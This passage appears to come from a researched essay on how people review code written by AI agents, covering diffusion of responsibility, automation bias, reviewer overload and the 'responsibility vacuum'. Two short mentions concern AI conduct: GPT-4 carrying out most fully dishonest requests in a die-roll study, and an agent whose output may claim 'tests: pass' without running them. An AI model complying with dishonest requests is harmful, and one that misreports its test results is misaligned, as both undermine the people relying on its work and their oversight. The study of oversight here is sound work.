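These results are only loosely relevant to carelessness. The participants cheated on purpose and for money, whereas nobody stood to gain from charging customers twice. At most, the experiments suggest that people feel less responsible for what they leave unsaid. Ana named the result she wanted and left the method to the agent. But she may not have thought of the guard, and an experiment on lying doesn't measure how often people forget things.

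The agents' responses may be more relevant. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task. People carried out 42%, even though they could earn a bonus for complying. A colleague who receives a bad request may object, which gives the person asking a chance to reconsider. If an agent just complies, that informal check is lost. Current agents may object more often than GPT-4 did, and a request that omits a safeguard is much harder to recognise as bad than a request to cheat.

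### When accountability makes people check

If people check less because they don't feel answerable for the result, holding them accountable should help. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots trained on highly automated cockpits, using simulated flights in which relying on the automation could lead to mistakes. Accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

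The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers found the pattern only when they looked back through their data, and careful pilots may simply be the kind of people who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere memory of having checked something isn't strong evidence that they did.

Imposed accountability has worked in some settings. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried it as a remedy in two populations. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants relied less on a faulty aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The result with pilots may have differed because professionals already feel answerable for their work, so an experimenter's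 demand adds little. The same may be true of experienced engineers. What people are accountable for probably matters too, since a manager who tracks how quickly Ben clears his queue is holding him accountable for speed.

Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier work by Mosier's group to support comprehension audits, in which people have to explain AI-assisted work without help from AI. They expect the prospect of an audit to make people understand their work better. It might, if it makes them feel more accountable, but the experiment with pilots suggests that a formal demand doesn't always do that.

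## Code review as a shared check

Long before teams used AI agents, engineers shared the job of catching mistakes by checking their own work and then having at least one colleague check it again. Studies from those years show what reviewers tended to notice, and what happened when a request for review went to a group instead of one person. They also give us a fairer standard for judging Ben, because even conscientious reviewers rarely caught subtle problems.

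### What reviewers noticed

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers at work at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers there, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. For 44% of the programmers, the top reason to review code was finding defects, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. About twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 were about errors in logic, most of them simple, such as an overlooked corner case. Only six were about high-level problems and five about security.

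*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports similar figures from Microsoft. About 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

Their title overstates what their data show. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure what share of the defects reviewers catch. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three of them identify defects. That is 15% of the comments whether the change had three defects or 30, but the reviewer caught all the defects in the first case and a tenth of them in the second.

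What developers told Bacchelli and Bird is better evidence. Some complained that colleagues looked only for easy errors, and one had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. The main obstacle seemed to be understanding the change. Surveyed programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than anything else a reviewer does, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review.

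Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers considered only 33% of review comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code before. By the reviewer's third review of the same part, the figure had risen to 67%. Reviewing the retry change required this kind of familiarity, because every line in the diff could be correct and the guard would still be missing. A reviewer who was new to payments could easily have approved it in 2012.

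*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9 million changes at Google and found that most drew no comments apart from the approval itself. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and got through review in under four hours. The paper also surveyed 44 developers who had recently submitted a change. All of them considered review at Google valuable, but only two said that the comments on their change had found a bug.

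A small change by an experienced author may leave little to say, so this isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. Google also had other aims for review. The early employee who introduced it there mainly wanted to make people write code that others could understand.

Review also spreads knowledge. Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, estimated that it increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. The median developer on Google's Chromium OS had changed 24 files but had changed or reviewed 43. If an agent reviews a change and no person reads it, the team loses this benefit even if the agent catches every defect.

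Failures seem to be more common where review is weak. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) examined three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Software quality was lower where reviewers covered fewer of the changes, discussed them less or knew less about the code. The researchers estimated that low participation could mean up to five extra defects in a component after release. Farrag and Saber note that low participation included approving changes without discussion.

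These are correlations, so poor review may not have caused all the extra defects. A team rushing to meet a deadline might write worse code and also review it less carefully. Still, a component whose reviewers rarely discuss anything is more worrying than a single approval without comments.

### One named reviewer or a whole group

When an engineer asks a whole team for a review, each member can leave it to the others, much like the listeners in the seizure experiment. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested a remedy at Meta in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023). Engineers there often send a change to a team because any member could review it, or because they don't know who understands the code best.

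In spring 2023, the researchers randomly split 12,500 authors into two equal groups. When an author in the first group asked only a team for a review, the request went ahead as usual. In the second group, software also assigned an individual reviewer to these requests, chosen at random from the three it ranked highest.

Naming a person as reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, not counting the time authors spent on corrections. Reviewers didn't seem to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change did not differ significantly. One engineer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, but the researchers found no slowdown in reviews of changes that already had a named reviewer.

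Authors were randomly chosen to get a named reviewer, so assigning one very probably caused the speed-up. Rigby and colleagues conclude that the bystander effect is real in code review. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The software tended to suggest active reviewers who had spent time on the author's earlier changes, and they may have responded faster than whoever would otherwise have volunteered. Team members may also hold back to avoid duplicating a colleague's work, which is a failure of coordination rather than a weaker sense of duty.

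The trial suggests that naming a reviewer affects when a review happens more than how carefully the reviewer checks the change. Ben already knew that the retry change was his to review, so if he checked it less carefully because an AI reviewer had gone first, naming him wouldn't obviously have helped.

*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser, and seems at first to contradict the Meta study. For about a third of the changes, the initial review request went only to a group, any member of which could respond. For most of the rest, it went only to named individuals. About a quarter of all the changes caused a regression, meaning that they broke something that had worked before.

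After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience, Kucera and colleagues found that the odds of a regression were 30% lower when a review request went to a group rather than an individual. If a change sent to an individual had a 26% chance of causing a regression, a similar change sent to a group would have about a 20% chance. Groups also accepted changes about three and a half hours sooner on average, but this difference was negligible compared with the effect of the number of revisions.

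Changes received an average of 1.16 completed reviews whether the request went to a group or an individual, so extra reviewers can't explain the fall in regressions. A change's author picks the reviewer for an individual request, whereas members of a group can volunteer for changes that they understand and have time to read. Kucera and colleagues think this difference may explain the result, though they didn't test it directly.

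Authors may not be choosing reviewers badly. In another trial at Meta, the software began to favour less busy reviewers, and authors passed over those who lacked the right experience. The Mozilla result may instead reflect which changes people sent to groups. The researchers could adjust for the size of a change but not for how risky its author thought it was. If authors sent their trickiest changes to an expert they trusted, individual requests would look less effective than they were.

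The two studies can both be right. Meta's trial didn't count defects, so its faster reviews may have caught more, fewer or just as many. The studies also made different comparisons. At Meta, software chose the named person and the team could still respond, while at Mozilla the usual alternative to a group was a person the author had picked. A team could get both benefits if the group promptly chose its own reviewer.

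Some teams send review requests to a group, but one person soon becomes responsible for each request. Some Mozilla teams delete the group request once a member takes the review, so that nobody else spends time on it. Mozilla teams also use automatic rules that block a change until someone in the group has reviewed it. At Google, many teams use software that assigns group requests to members in turn, taking workload and holidays into account.

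In theory, a shared queue is faster because whoever is free can take the next task. But Kucera and colleagues cite research on real queues in which people often worked better when tasks were assigned to them individually, apparently because they felt more responsible. The two effects may have cancelled each other out at Mozilla.

Meta's trial is the stronger evidence on speed because it was an experiment. The only evidence on quality is Mozilla's correlation, which comes from a single project. Neither study shows whether people review code more carefully when they know nobody else will look at it.

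### How many reviewers help

A team could also respond to missed defects by asking for more reviewers, but going beyond two may help little. Rigby and Bird compared projects at Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD and found that most had settled on two. Developers at Microsoft typically invited three or four people to review a change, but only two took part. When more than two did, the number of comments barely rose. Rigby and Bird also cite an experiment at the telecoms company Lucent, in which two reviewers found as many defects as four.

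Google is a partial exception. Fewer than a quarter of the changes that Sadowski and colleagues studied had more than one reviewer, and changes with more reviewers received more comments. Larger changes tend to attract both more reviewers and more comments, so this doesn't show that the extra reviewers found more defects.

Each extra reviewer would find fewer new defects than the last, even if everyone made a full effort. If each reviewer independently finds 60% of defects, the first finds 60 out of 100, the second adds 24 and the third adds about 10. So a third reviewer who adds little isn't proof of diffusion of responsibility.

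Security is a harder test, because reviewers may miss a vulnerability if they don't know what to look for. Many open-source developers believe in "Linus's law", which holds that any bug becomes easy to find if enough people look at the code. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues tested this on the Chromium browser in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (2014). They found that files reviewed by more developers were more likely to contain vulnerabilities, even after they accounted for file size.

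In contrast, *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016), another study of Chromium, gives initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at finding security issues. Only about 1% of review comments dealt with security, and reviewers tended to miss problems such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it.

The most likely explanation is that dangerous code attracts more reviewers, so the files with the most reviewers could have the most vulnerabilities even if each extra reviewer helped. Meneely and colleagues also found fewer vulnerabilities in files whose reviewers had experience fixing them. Together with the results on familiarity at Microsoft and expertise in the open-source projects, this suggests that choosing a knowledgeable reviewer usually matters more than adding another one.

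### When two checks are worse than one

Adding a second reviewer does more harm than good if people then review so much less carefully that two of them find fewer defects than one would alone. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds a given defect with probability 0.6. If a second reviewer is just as good and they miss defects independently, both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair finds it with probability 0.84.

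Now suppose each reviewer tries less hard because of the other, and finds the defect with probability p. The pair finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is lower than 0.6 when p is below about 0.37. Each reviewer would have to become almost 40% less effective before the pair did worse than one person alone.

Two reviewers seem unlikely to loaf that much. In the shouting experiment, students who believed they had one partner shouted at 82% of the intensity they reached alone. If reviewers eased off by the same proportion, each would find about 49% of defects and the pair would find 74%. Shouting is a crude guide to reviewing, but by this estimate the team would lose less than half of what the second reviewer could have added.

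Two reviewers gain less from working together when they tend to miss the same defects. Suppose that half of all defects are obvious and half are obscure, and that each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the obscure ones, or 60% overall. Together they find 99% of the obvious defects and 51% of the obscure ones, or 75% in total, instead of the 84% they would find if their misses were independent. They can also ease off slightly less before the pair does worse than one careful reviewer, which happens once each finds fewer than 40% of defects.

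Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 of 100 defects, and the team adds an agent that catches 50. If the reviewer reads as carefully as before and misses defects independently of the agent, they will find 30 of the 50 that the agent misses, for a total of 80. They need to find only 10 of those 50 to keep the total at 60, so their detection rate could fall by two thirds, from 60% to 20%, before the team caught fewer defects than the reviewer did alone.

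This margin shrinks quickly when the person and the agent tend to miss the same defects. In the table below, only the overlap between the defects they catch changes from row to row. The agent always catches 50% of all defects, and a careful person always catches 60%.

| Share of the agent's misses that a careful person catches | Total caught if the person stays careful | How far that share can fall before the agent makes things worse |
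|---|---|---|
| 60% (independent) | 80% | by two thirds |
| 40% | 70% | by half |
| 30% | 65% | by a third |
| 20% | 60% | not at all |

In the last row, the agent catches only defects that the person would have caught anyway, so it adds nothing even if the person stays careful. Any loss of care leaves the team worse off than without the agent. A team that knows only that its agent catches half of all defects can't tell which row applies to it.

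Anthropic's test of its automated reviewer gives some evidence about the overlap. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, all of which people had missed, so it didn't share all of their blind spots. But the table depends on how many of an agent's misses people would catch, which the test didn't measure. To measure that, a team would have to collect defects that its agent misses and see how many of them a careful person finds.

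The overlap probably varies by type of defect. The defects that reviewers at Microsoft pointed out were mostly simple logic errors, and an agent that reads the same diff can find many of those too. If people and agents both tend to overlook missing code, such as the guard, review can have a high overall detection rate and still often miss the kind of defect that made customers pay twice.

Easing off can also be sensible when a tool does part of the checking. Google's review tool runs automated analysers that flag problems such as poor formatting, and Sadowski and colleagues say this lets reviewers concentrate on whether the code is easy to understand and maintain. Reviewers who stop checking formatting aren't loafing if they put the effort into something the tool can't judge, but they need to know what the tool covers. An analyser looks for specific, known problems, whereas Ben couldn't tell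 from the AI reviewer's lack of comments whether it had checked for double charging.

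## How closely people review agents' changes

Researchers can count how often people review agents' changes in ordinary work because many GitHub projects have public pull requests and review comments. Estimates of the share of agents' merged changes that nobody reviewed except the author or the person who invoked the agent range from 29% to 79%. Much of this variation comes from when the researchers looked, which projects they chose and whom they counted as a reviewer.

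### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research draws on one dataset. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset covers 116,211 projects and ends on 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a smaller part of it, 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, because this part includes the reviews and comments. (A star is a GitHub user's bookmark and a rough sign of a project's popularity.)

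Codex accounts for about 65% of the pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev, according to the counts in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025 (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025), so most of these pull requests come from its first eleven weeks. Agents have improved a great deal since then. AIDev is therefore better evidence of how people treated agents' work in 2025 than of how good that work is now.

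### When a person's name is on the change

An agent can submit a change from its own account or from the account of the person who invoked it. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared the two using AIDev. They also collected 174,567 pull requests from the same projects and period that AIDev doesn't attribute to agents. (Some of these surely contain AI-written code that nobody labelled.)

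Among merged agent changes submitted from a person's account, 79.0% had no review or comment from another person, compared with 19.8% of merged changes made by people alone. Only 1.3% of pull requests submitted from an agent's own account closed without a comment or review from anyone on the project.

People might review an agent's change less carefully when it carries a human's name. If colleagues see Ana's name on a pull request, they may assume that she has already checked the agent's work, which would be diffusion of responsibility. Less careful review could also have several other explanations.

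The counting rule accounts for some of the difference. Gao and colleagues left out comments by whoever opened the pull request, so Ana's comments count as feedback if the agent's account opened it but not if hers did. The same behavior could therefore put the change in either category. Her comments also might not amount to a review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people who get involved in agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than separately evaluating its work.

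The two groups also contain different agents. The agent-account group probably consists largely of work by Copilot and Devin, which have their own accounts. Together they submitted 9,797 of the pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev, which is close to the group's 8,596 closed pull requests. A project's maintainer typically starts Copilot by assigning it a task on GitHub and then reviews the result there. Developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from their own tools, where they can ask for corrections before anyone else sees the code.

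Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged changes by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found large differences between agents in how often review changed the code. Reviewers gave feedback that led to revisions, or corrected the code directly, in 29 of Copilot's 49 changes, 25 of Devin's 107 and only one of Codex's 167.

Agents may also have been doing easier tasks, which Gao and colleagues suspect but didn't check. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) sorts the same AIDev pull requests by purpose and reports that 43% added features, 24% fixed bugs and only 12% changed documentation. Routine documentation therefore can't explain most of the unreviewed changes, though a new feature can also be tiny.

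Finally, some developers may have had nobody to ask for a review, since even a project with thousands of stars can have only one active developer. Gao and colleagues pooled all the pull requests, so a few people who merged many of their own agents' changes could have a big effect on the total.

Merged changes made with agents got the least scrutiny when they came from people who seemed to have written none of the project's existing code. Of these changes, 87% had no outside feedback, and they took about four hours on average to merge. When such people submitted changes without an agent, only 23% of the merged changes had no outside feedback, and merging took almost four days. The researchers didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these apparent newcomers may have been maintainers merging their own work.

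The 79% figure is good evidence that in mid-2025 many changes made by agents entered popular projects with no visible sign that a second person had looked at them, but weak evidence that this happened because they were submitted under a person's name. To test that, a project could randomly vary which account submits an agent's changes and see whether colleagues respond differently.

Most projects also seem to have had no rule about who should check agents' changes. Of 145 projects whose documents contained words such as "agent" or the name of a coding agent, only 19 gave any guidance on using one.

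### Whether the invoker counts as a reviewer

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 3,000 projects with at least ten stars, balanced by size and level of agent use, and could retrieve 2,860 of them. Every project had pull requests from both agents and people. The researchers worked out who had taken part in reviewing each project's merged changes, then averaged across projects, weighting each equally so that a few busy projects would not dominate the result.

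| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Together, the top two rows show that no outside person reviewed about 75% of agents' changes and 52% of people's. The first figure is close to the 79% that Gao and colleagues found, but the second is far above their 20%. The gap between agents' and people's changes is 23 percentage points by this method, rather than 59. In a typical small project, people also often merge their own changes without a second person reviewing them.

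Agarwal and colleagues also compared agents' and people's changes within each of 1,553 projects. The agents' changes were still more likely to have only the invoker or author in the review, so differences between projects don't fully explain the gap.

Whether agents' changes get independent review more or less often than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is a tool, the person who invoked it is the author, and a review by that person alone isn't independent. By this count, 25.4% of agents' changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of people's changes. If the agent is the author, the invoker's review counts as independent, and the figure for agents' changes, based on the same reviews, rises to 65.5%.

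Counting the invoker as a reviewer has some merit. Ana didn't write the retry code, so she could read it without an author's attachment. She might notice a clumsy design or an obvious bug as easily as anyone else. But she also wants the task finished, and she wrote the request, which, like the code, left out the guard against double charging. If she hadn't thought of the guard when she asked for the change, she would be less likely than a colleague to notice that the code lacked it.

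It may help to count how many people could understand the code. Someone who writes a change by hand usually understands it, so with one outside reviewer, two people do. If an agent writes the change and only the invoker reads it, at most one person does. By this count, at most about a quarter of agents' changes had two people who could have understood them, compared with almost half of people's changes. Not counting the invoker as a reviewer is therefore more useful for a team that relies on a second person to catch what the first one missed.

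### Fewer changes now go in without any review

Agarwal and colleagues followed their projects until February 2026, six months after the AIDev data ends. When they pooled all the pull requests, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%. The share for people's changes stayed at about 14%.

The median time to merge an agent's change rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. Merge times for people's changes also rose, from about five hours to eight.

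The picture from AIDev is partly out of date because it comes from a time when coding agents were new and people often merged their output unchecked. But in this trend, a change counts as reviewed even if only the person who invoked the agent reviewed it. Independent review has grown only modestly, and Agarwal and colleagues think most of the improvement came from more changes getting some review, with much less coming from extra people joining in.

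People review some types of agents' changes more often than others. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, nobody reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the figure was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects decide which of the agents' changes to review by how risky the changes look.

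This is a reasonable way to use limited time, but tests may be a poor place to save it. A bad test does no immediate damage, but later reviewers may rely on it. For example, the agent's tests for the retry change reassured Ben, but they didn't cover the dangerous case.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

A change can get a review that is too light to catch anything. *Habituation at the Gate* looks for signs of this among 400 people in AIDev who each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests, with 11,429 reviews between them. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (Most of the other reviews only left comments, so the low figures don't mean that reviewers rejected two thirds of the changes.)

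The shift looks larger between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, with approvals rising from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on particular lines of code falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

The researchers think the most likely explanation is habituation, where people look less carefully after approving many changes without trouble. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong will approve the change and comment little. The researchers did not measure code quality, and the main agents all received updates during 2025.

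The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of time passing. Experience predicted approval and the date barely did, which counts against the idea that reviewers were just responding to better agents. But experience can also improve the code, because people who work with an agent learn which tasks suit it and how to describe them. Approval rose most clearly among reviewers of Copilot's changes, some of whom had probably assigned the tasks themselves. If their requests got better, they had good reason to approve more of the results.

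Approvals of people's changes fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' changes in the same projects rose from 30.7% to about 40% over roughly the same period. Workload could also have contributed to the rise in approvals of agents' changes. The median time between a pull request opening and a person reviewing it increased from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that reviewers had longer queues, and a reviewer may approve things just to clear a long queue. But that should have raised approvals of people's changes too. Agents might have taken over the easy tasks and left people with the hard ones, though the agents' own changes didn't become smaller.

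Justified trust and habituation explain these data about equally well, and the experiments on automation complacency suggest that the two can occur together. A payment service needs experienced reviewers to still catch the rare serious flaw, but approval rates don't measure whether they would. Neither explanation requires a shared duty, so either could occur without diffusion of responsibility.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that they found the opposite trend, towards more oversight. The two findings are compatible, because a project can review more of its agents' changes while its regular reviewers spend less effort on each one.

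### Open-source AI projects in 2026

The most recent figures come from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied 2,135 public projects from organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

In June 2026, someone other than the author reviewed 71% of the merged changes that carried traces of AI use and 79% of the others. When the researchers gave more weight to projects with more core contributors, both figures were about 78%. Review was far more common than in the AIDev projects a year earlier. Many of these organisations have professional teams, which probably helps explain this. The counting rule may also raise the figures, because when an agent submits a change from its own account, the person who invoked it counts as a reviewer other than the author.

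People reviewed changes much less often when they came from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. Part of the fall in review came from projects that entered the data later. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes.

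Even where people did review changes, their comments became less frequent. In early 2024, there were about four comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.8 on changes without traces of AI and 1.4 on changes with them.

Much of this fall came from changes getting longer. Dividing the study's totals by the number of reviewed pull requests shows that the average change without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.1. Comments per line fell by more than half. Changes with AI traces were longer still, at about 770 lines, and also received 1.1 comments each. Reviewers may tend to leave one or two comments on a change whatever its length. If so, longer changes get fewer comments per line even if nobody has become more careless. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which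 people often have no reason to read.

The similarity between the two groups doesn't show that people treat AI-written code like any other code. Many AI tools leave no trace in a pull request, so the group without traces certainly contains a lot of AI-written code. The researchers found traces in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 and describe that as the minimum share involving AI.

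### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. When part of an AI-written change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block the change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a person's change. Only 5.5% would approve the AI-written change and note their uncertainty, compared with 19.8% for a person's.

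*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to report other answers from the same survey, since both papers describe the same recruitment and the same number of responses. The survey asked respondents how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For a refactoring, 52.3% said they would be likely to accept a person's work, and 19.7% said the same of an AI's. For added tests, the figures were 79.5% for a person's work and 61.5% for an AI's.

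These practitioners say they treat certain types of change more cautiously when AI wrote them, but Agarwal and colleagues found that projects often left agents' changes of those types without human review, including 41% of refactorings and 69% of test changes. Changes written by people were much more likely to get a review, whatever their type.

The survey's respondents may still have answered truthfully. Part of the sample came from reviewers in AIDev's projects who had posted at least one review comment, which would leave out people who merge changes without commenting. The survey also asked about reviewing a pull request, and developers who merge their own agent's work may not think of that as reviewing. Habits may have changed since mid-2025. The question about accepting AI's changes always came after the question about accepting people's, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate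 the difference.

Experiments on actual behaviour give less support to the claim that people are more cautious with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference to their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

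People may still work harder on AI-written code once they start reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and others of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when AI had written the code. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, people also looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated. So the strict reviewers in the survey may be describing their own reviews accurately, while many other changes never reach a reviewer that strict.

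### What the public record leaves out

Comments and approvals are imperfect signs of attention. They don't show how long Ben spent on a diff, and Ana could read every line in her own editor before submitting the change, which GitHub wouldn't record. Some decisions are clearly made out of sight. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found no visible reason for a third of the rejections, though there presumably was a reason for each.

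Private companies may also behave differently from open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers who may answer to nobody. A company can pay people to review changes and can block any change that lacks approval, but it can also set deadlines that make people rush. The AI organisations in the study by Bodkin and colleagues are perhaps the closest to private companies, but the study covers only the code they publish.

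None of these repository studies measured harm, either. To do so, researchers would have to trace failures to the changes that caused them and compare reviewed changes with unreviewed ones of similar risk. Merging a spelling fix unread carries almost no risk, so a high unreviewed share could be harmless if people skip only changes like that. There could also be serious problems where the share is low. The retry change had Ben's approval, so a study of review coverage would have counted it as reviewed.

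## Approval without understanding

A reviewer who has too little time may approve a change without understanding it, even if nobody else could catch its flaws. Suppose Ben is the payment service's only reviewer, the team has no AI reviewer, and he knows that Ana never checks her agent's work. If he has one afternoon to review 30 changes, he will still skim most of them. The cause is overload rather than diffusion of responsibility, since his sense of duty may be as strong as ever.

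Overload and diffusion are easy to confuse because both can result in an approval with few comments. They may also occur together, since agents give people more changes to review and can do some of the reviewing.

### Overloaded reviewers and absent authors

Greiler makes a similar distinction in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, based on more than ten years of advising companies on code review. In "code review surrender", reviewers still value review but can't keep up, so changes wait, get a superficial look or are merged without review. In "code review exploitation", authors haven't checked their own work, or reviewers can't tell whether the authors have. The reviewer then has to do the author's checking too, and may feel exploited.

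Reviewers can approve changes they don't understand even when every author is careful, because working out what a good change is for still takes time. Reviewers used to be able to keep up because writing a change usually took longer than checking it. With agents, checking often takes longer.

Exploitation is closer to diffusion of responsibility. If Ana skips her own check because Ben will do one, that is both exploitation and diffusion. But Greiler's term also covers authors who can't keep up with the changes their agents produce, authors who lack the skill to judge the code, and even cases where Ana has checked every line but Ben has no way of knowing. Greiler expects exploitation to lead to surrender, since people withdraw from work that seems unfair or endless.

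Greiler cites company data consistent with this. At Salesforce, the volume of code grew by about 30%, but the time people spent reviewing the largest pull requests levelled off or fell. In a 2026 Faros AI report covering 22,000 developers, higher AI adoption was associated with a 31% rise in pull requests merged without review. Greiler warns that such figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. The figures also don't distinguish surrender from a deliberate decision to stop reviewing low-risk changes.

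### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that overload can leave nobody responsible for a change. Their argument depends on the distinction between authority and capacity. A person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation treats them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the decision does and how it could fail well enough to answer for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the code as well as expertise.

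A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision was made but nobody had both authority and capacity. (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju had already used the term in 2025, for the monitoring of AI in healthcare.)

Romanchuk and Bondar call it "ritual review" when a person's approval no longer depends on whether they understand the change. The reviewer relies instead on proxy signals, such as passing tests, that stand in for reading the code. Some of these signals are weaker than they look. In one of the paper's examples, a program treats the text "tests: pass" in an agent's output as proof that the tests passed, though the agent may never have run them.

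The retry change may have involved diffusion without a vacuum if Ben had a free afternoon and knew about payments, because he then had both authority and capacity and just didn't use the capacity. If he was the only reviewer and had 30 changes to clear, there could have been a vacuum but no diffusion.

Romanchuk and Bondar show how a vacuum arises by comparing G, the rate at which changes that need approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Suppose Ben has two hours a day for review and a proper check takes 20 minutes, so H is six changes a day. If 30 arrive a day, G is five times H, and he has only four minutes for each.

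They argue that when G is far above H, ritual review takes over and a vacuum follows, provided that five conditions hold:

- Agents can produce changes faster than any fixed group of people can verify them.
- A person must formally approve each change.
- Nobody owns the changes as a batch.
- The organisation puts speed ahead of careful checking.
- Authority applies to each change separately, rather than to a batch or a whole system.

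They limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or costly to get wrong, in which they include merging and deploying code.

The paper has no data. Romanchuk and Bondar say their conclusion follows from the assumptions and needs no empirical validation. The logic is sound, since people can't understand changes they have no time to understand. But only evidence can show whether real teams meet the conditions. The paper also gives no way to measure H, so a team couldn't easily tell whether it had passed its limit.

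The first condition is plausible. Merged code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, so someone who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would now need eight hours a day to read the same share of colleagues' code at the same speed.

The fourth condition, pressure to be fast, matters because without it Ben could check six changes a day properly and leave the other 24 in the queue. Features would arrive late, but he wouldn't approve anything blindly. The backlog would grow by 24 changes daily, though, so the team would eventually have to slow its agents down or tell Ben to hurry.

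Because of the third and fifth conditions, the conclusion no longer follows if somebody owns the changes as a batch. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this and list batch ownership as one of three ways to avoid the problem, along with limiting the number of changes and letting automated systems approve them while the organisation as a whole answers for the results. So the paper gives a reason to doubt individual approval at high volume, but it doesn't show that using many agents must leave nobody responsible.

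### A threshold or a gradual decline

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that review fails suddenly. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, they argue, reviewers have too little time to understand a change, and review stops working as a check. They call this a "phase transition" but give no value for τ and no evidence of a sudden drop.

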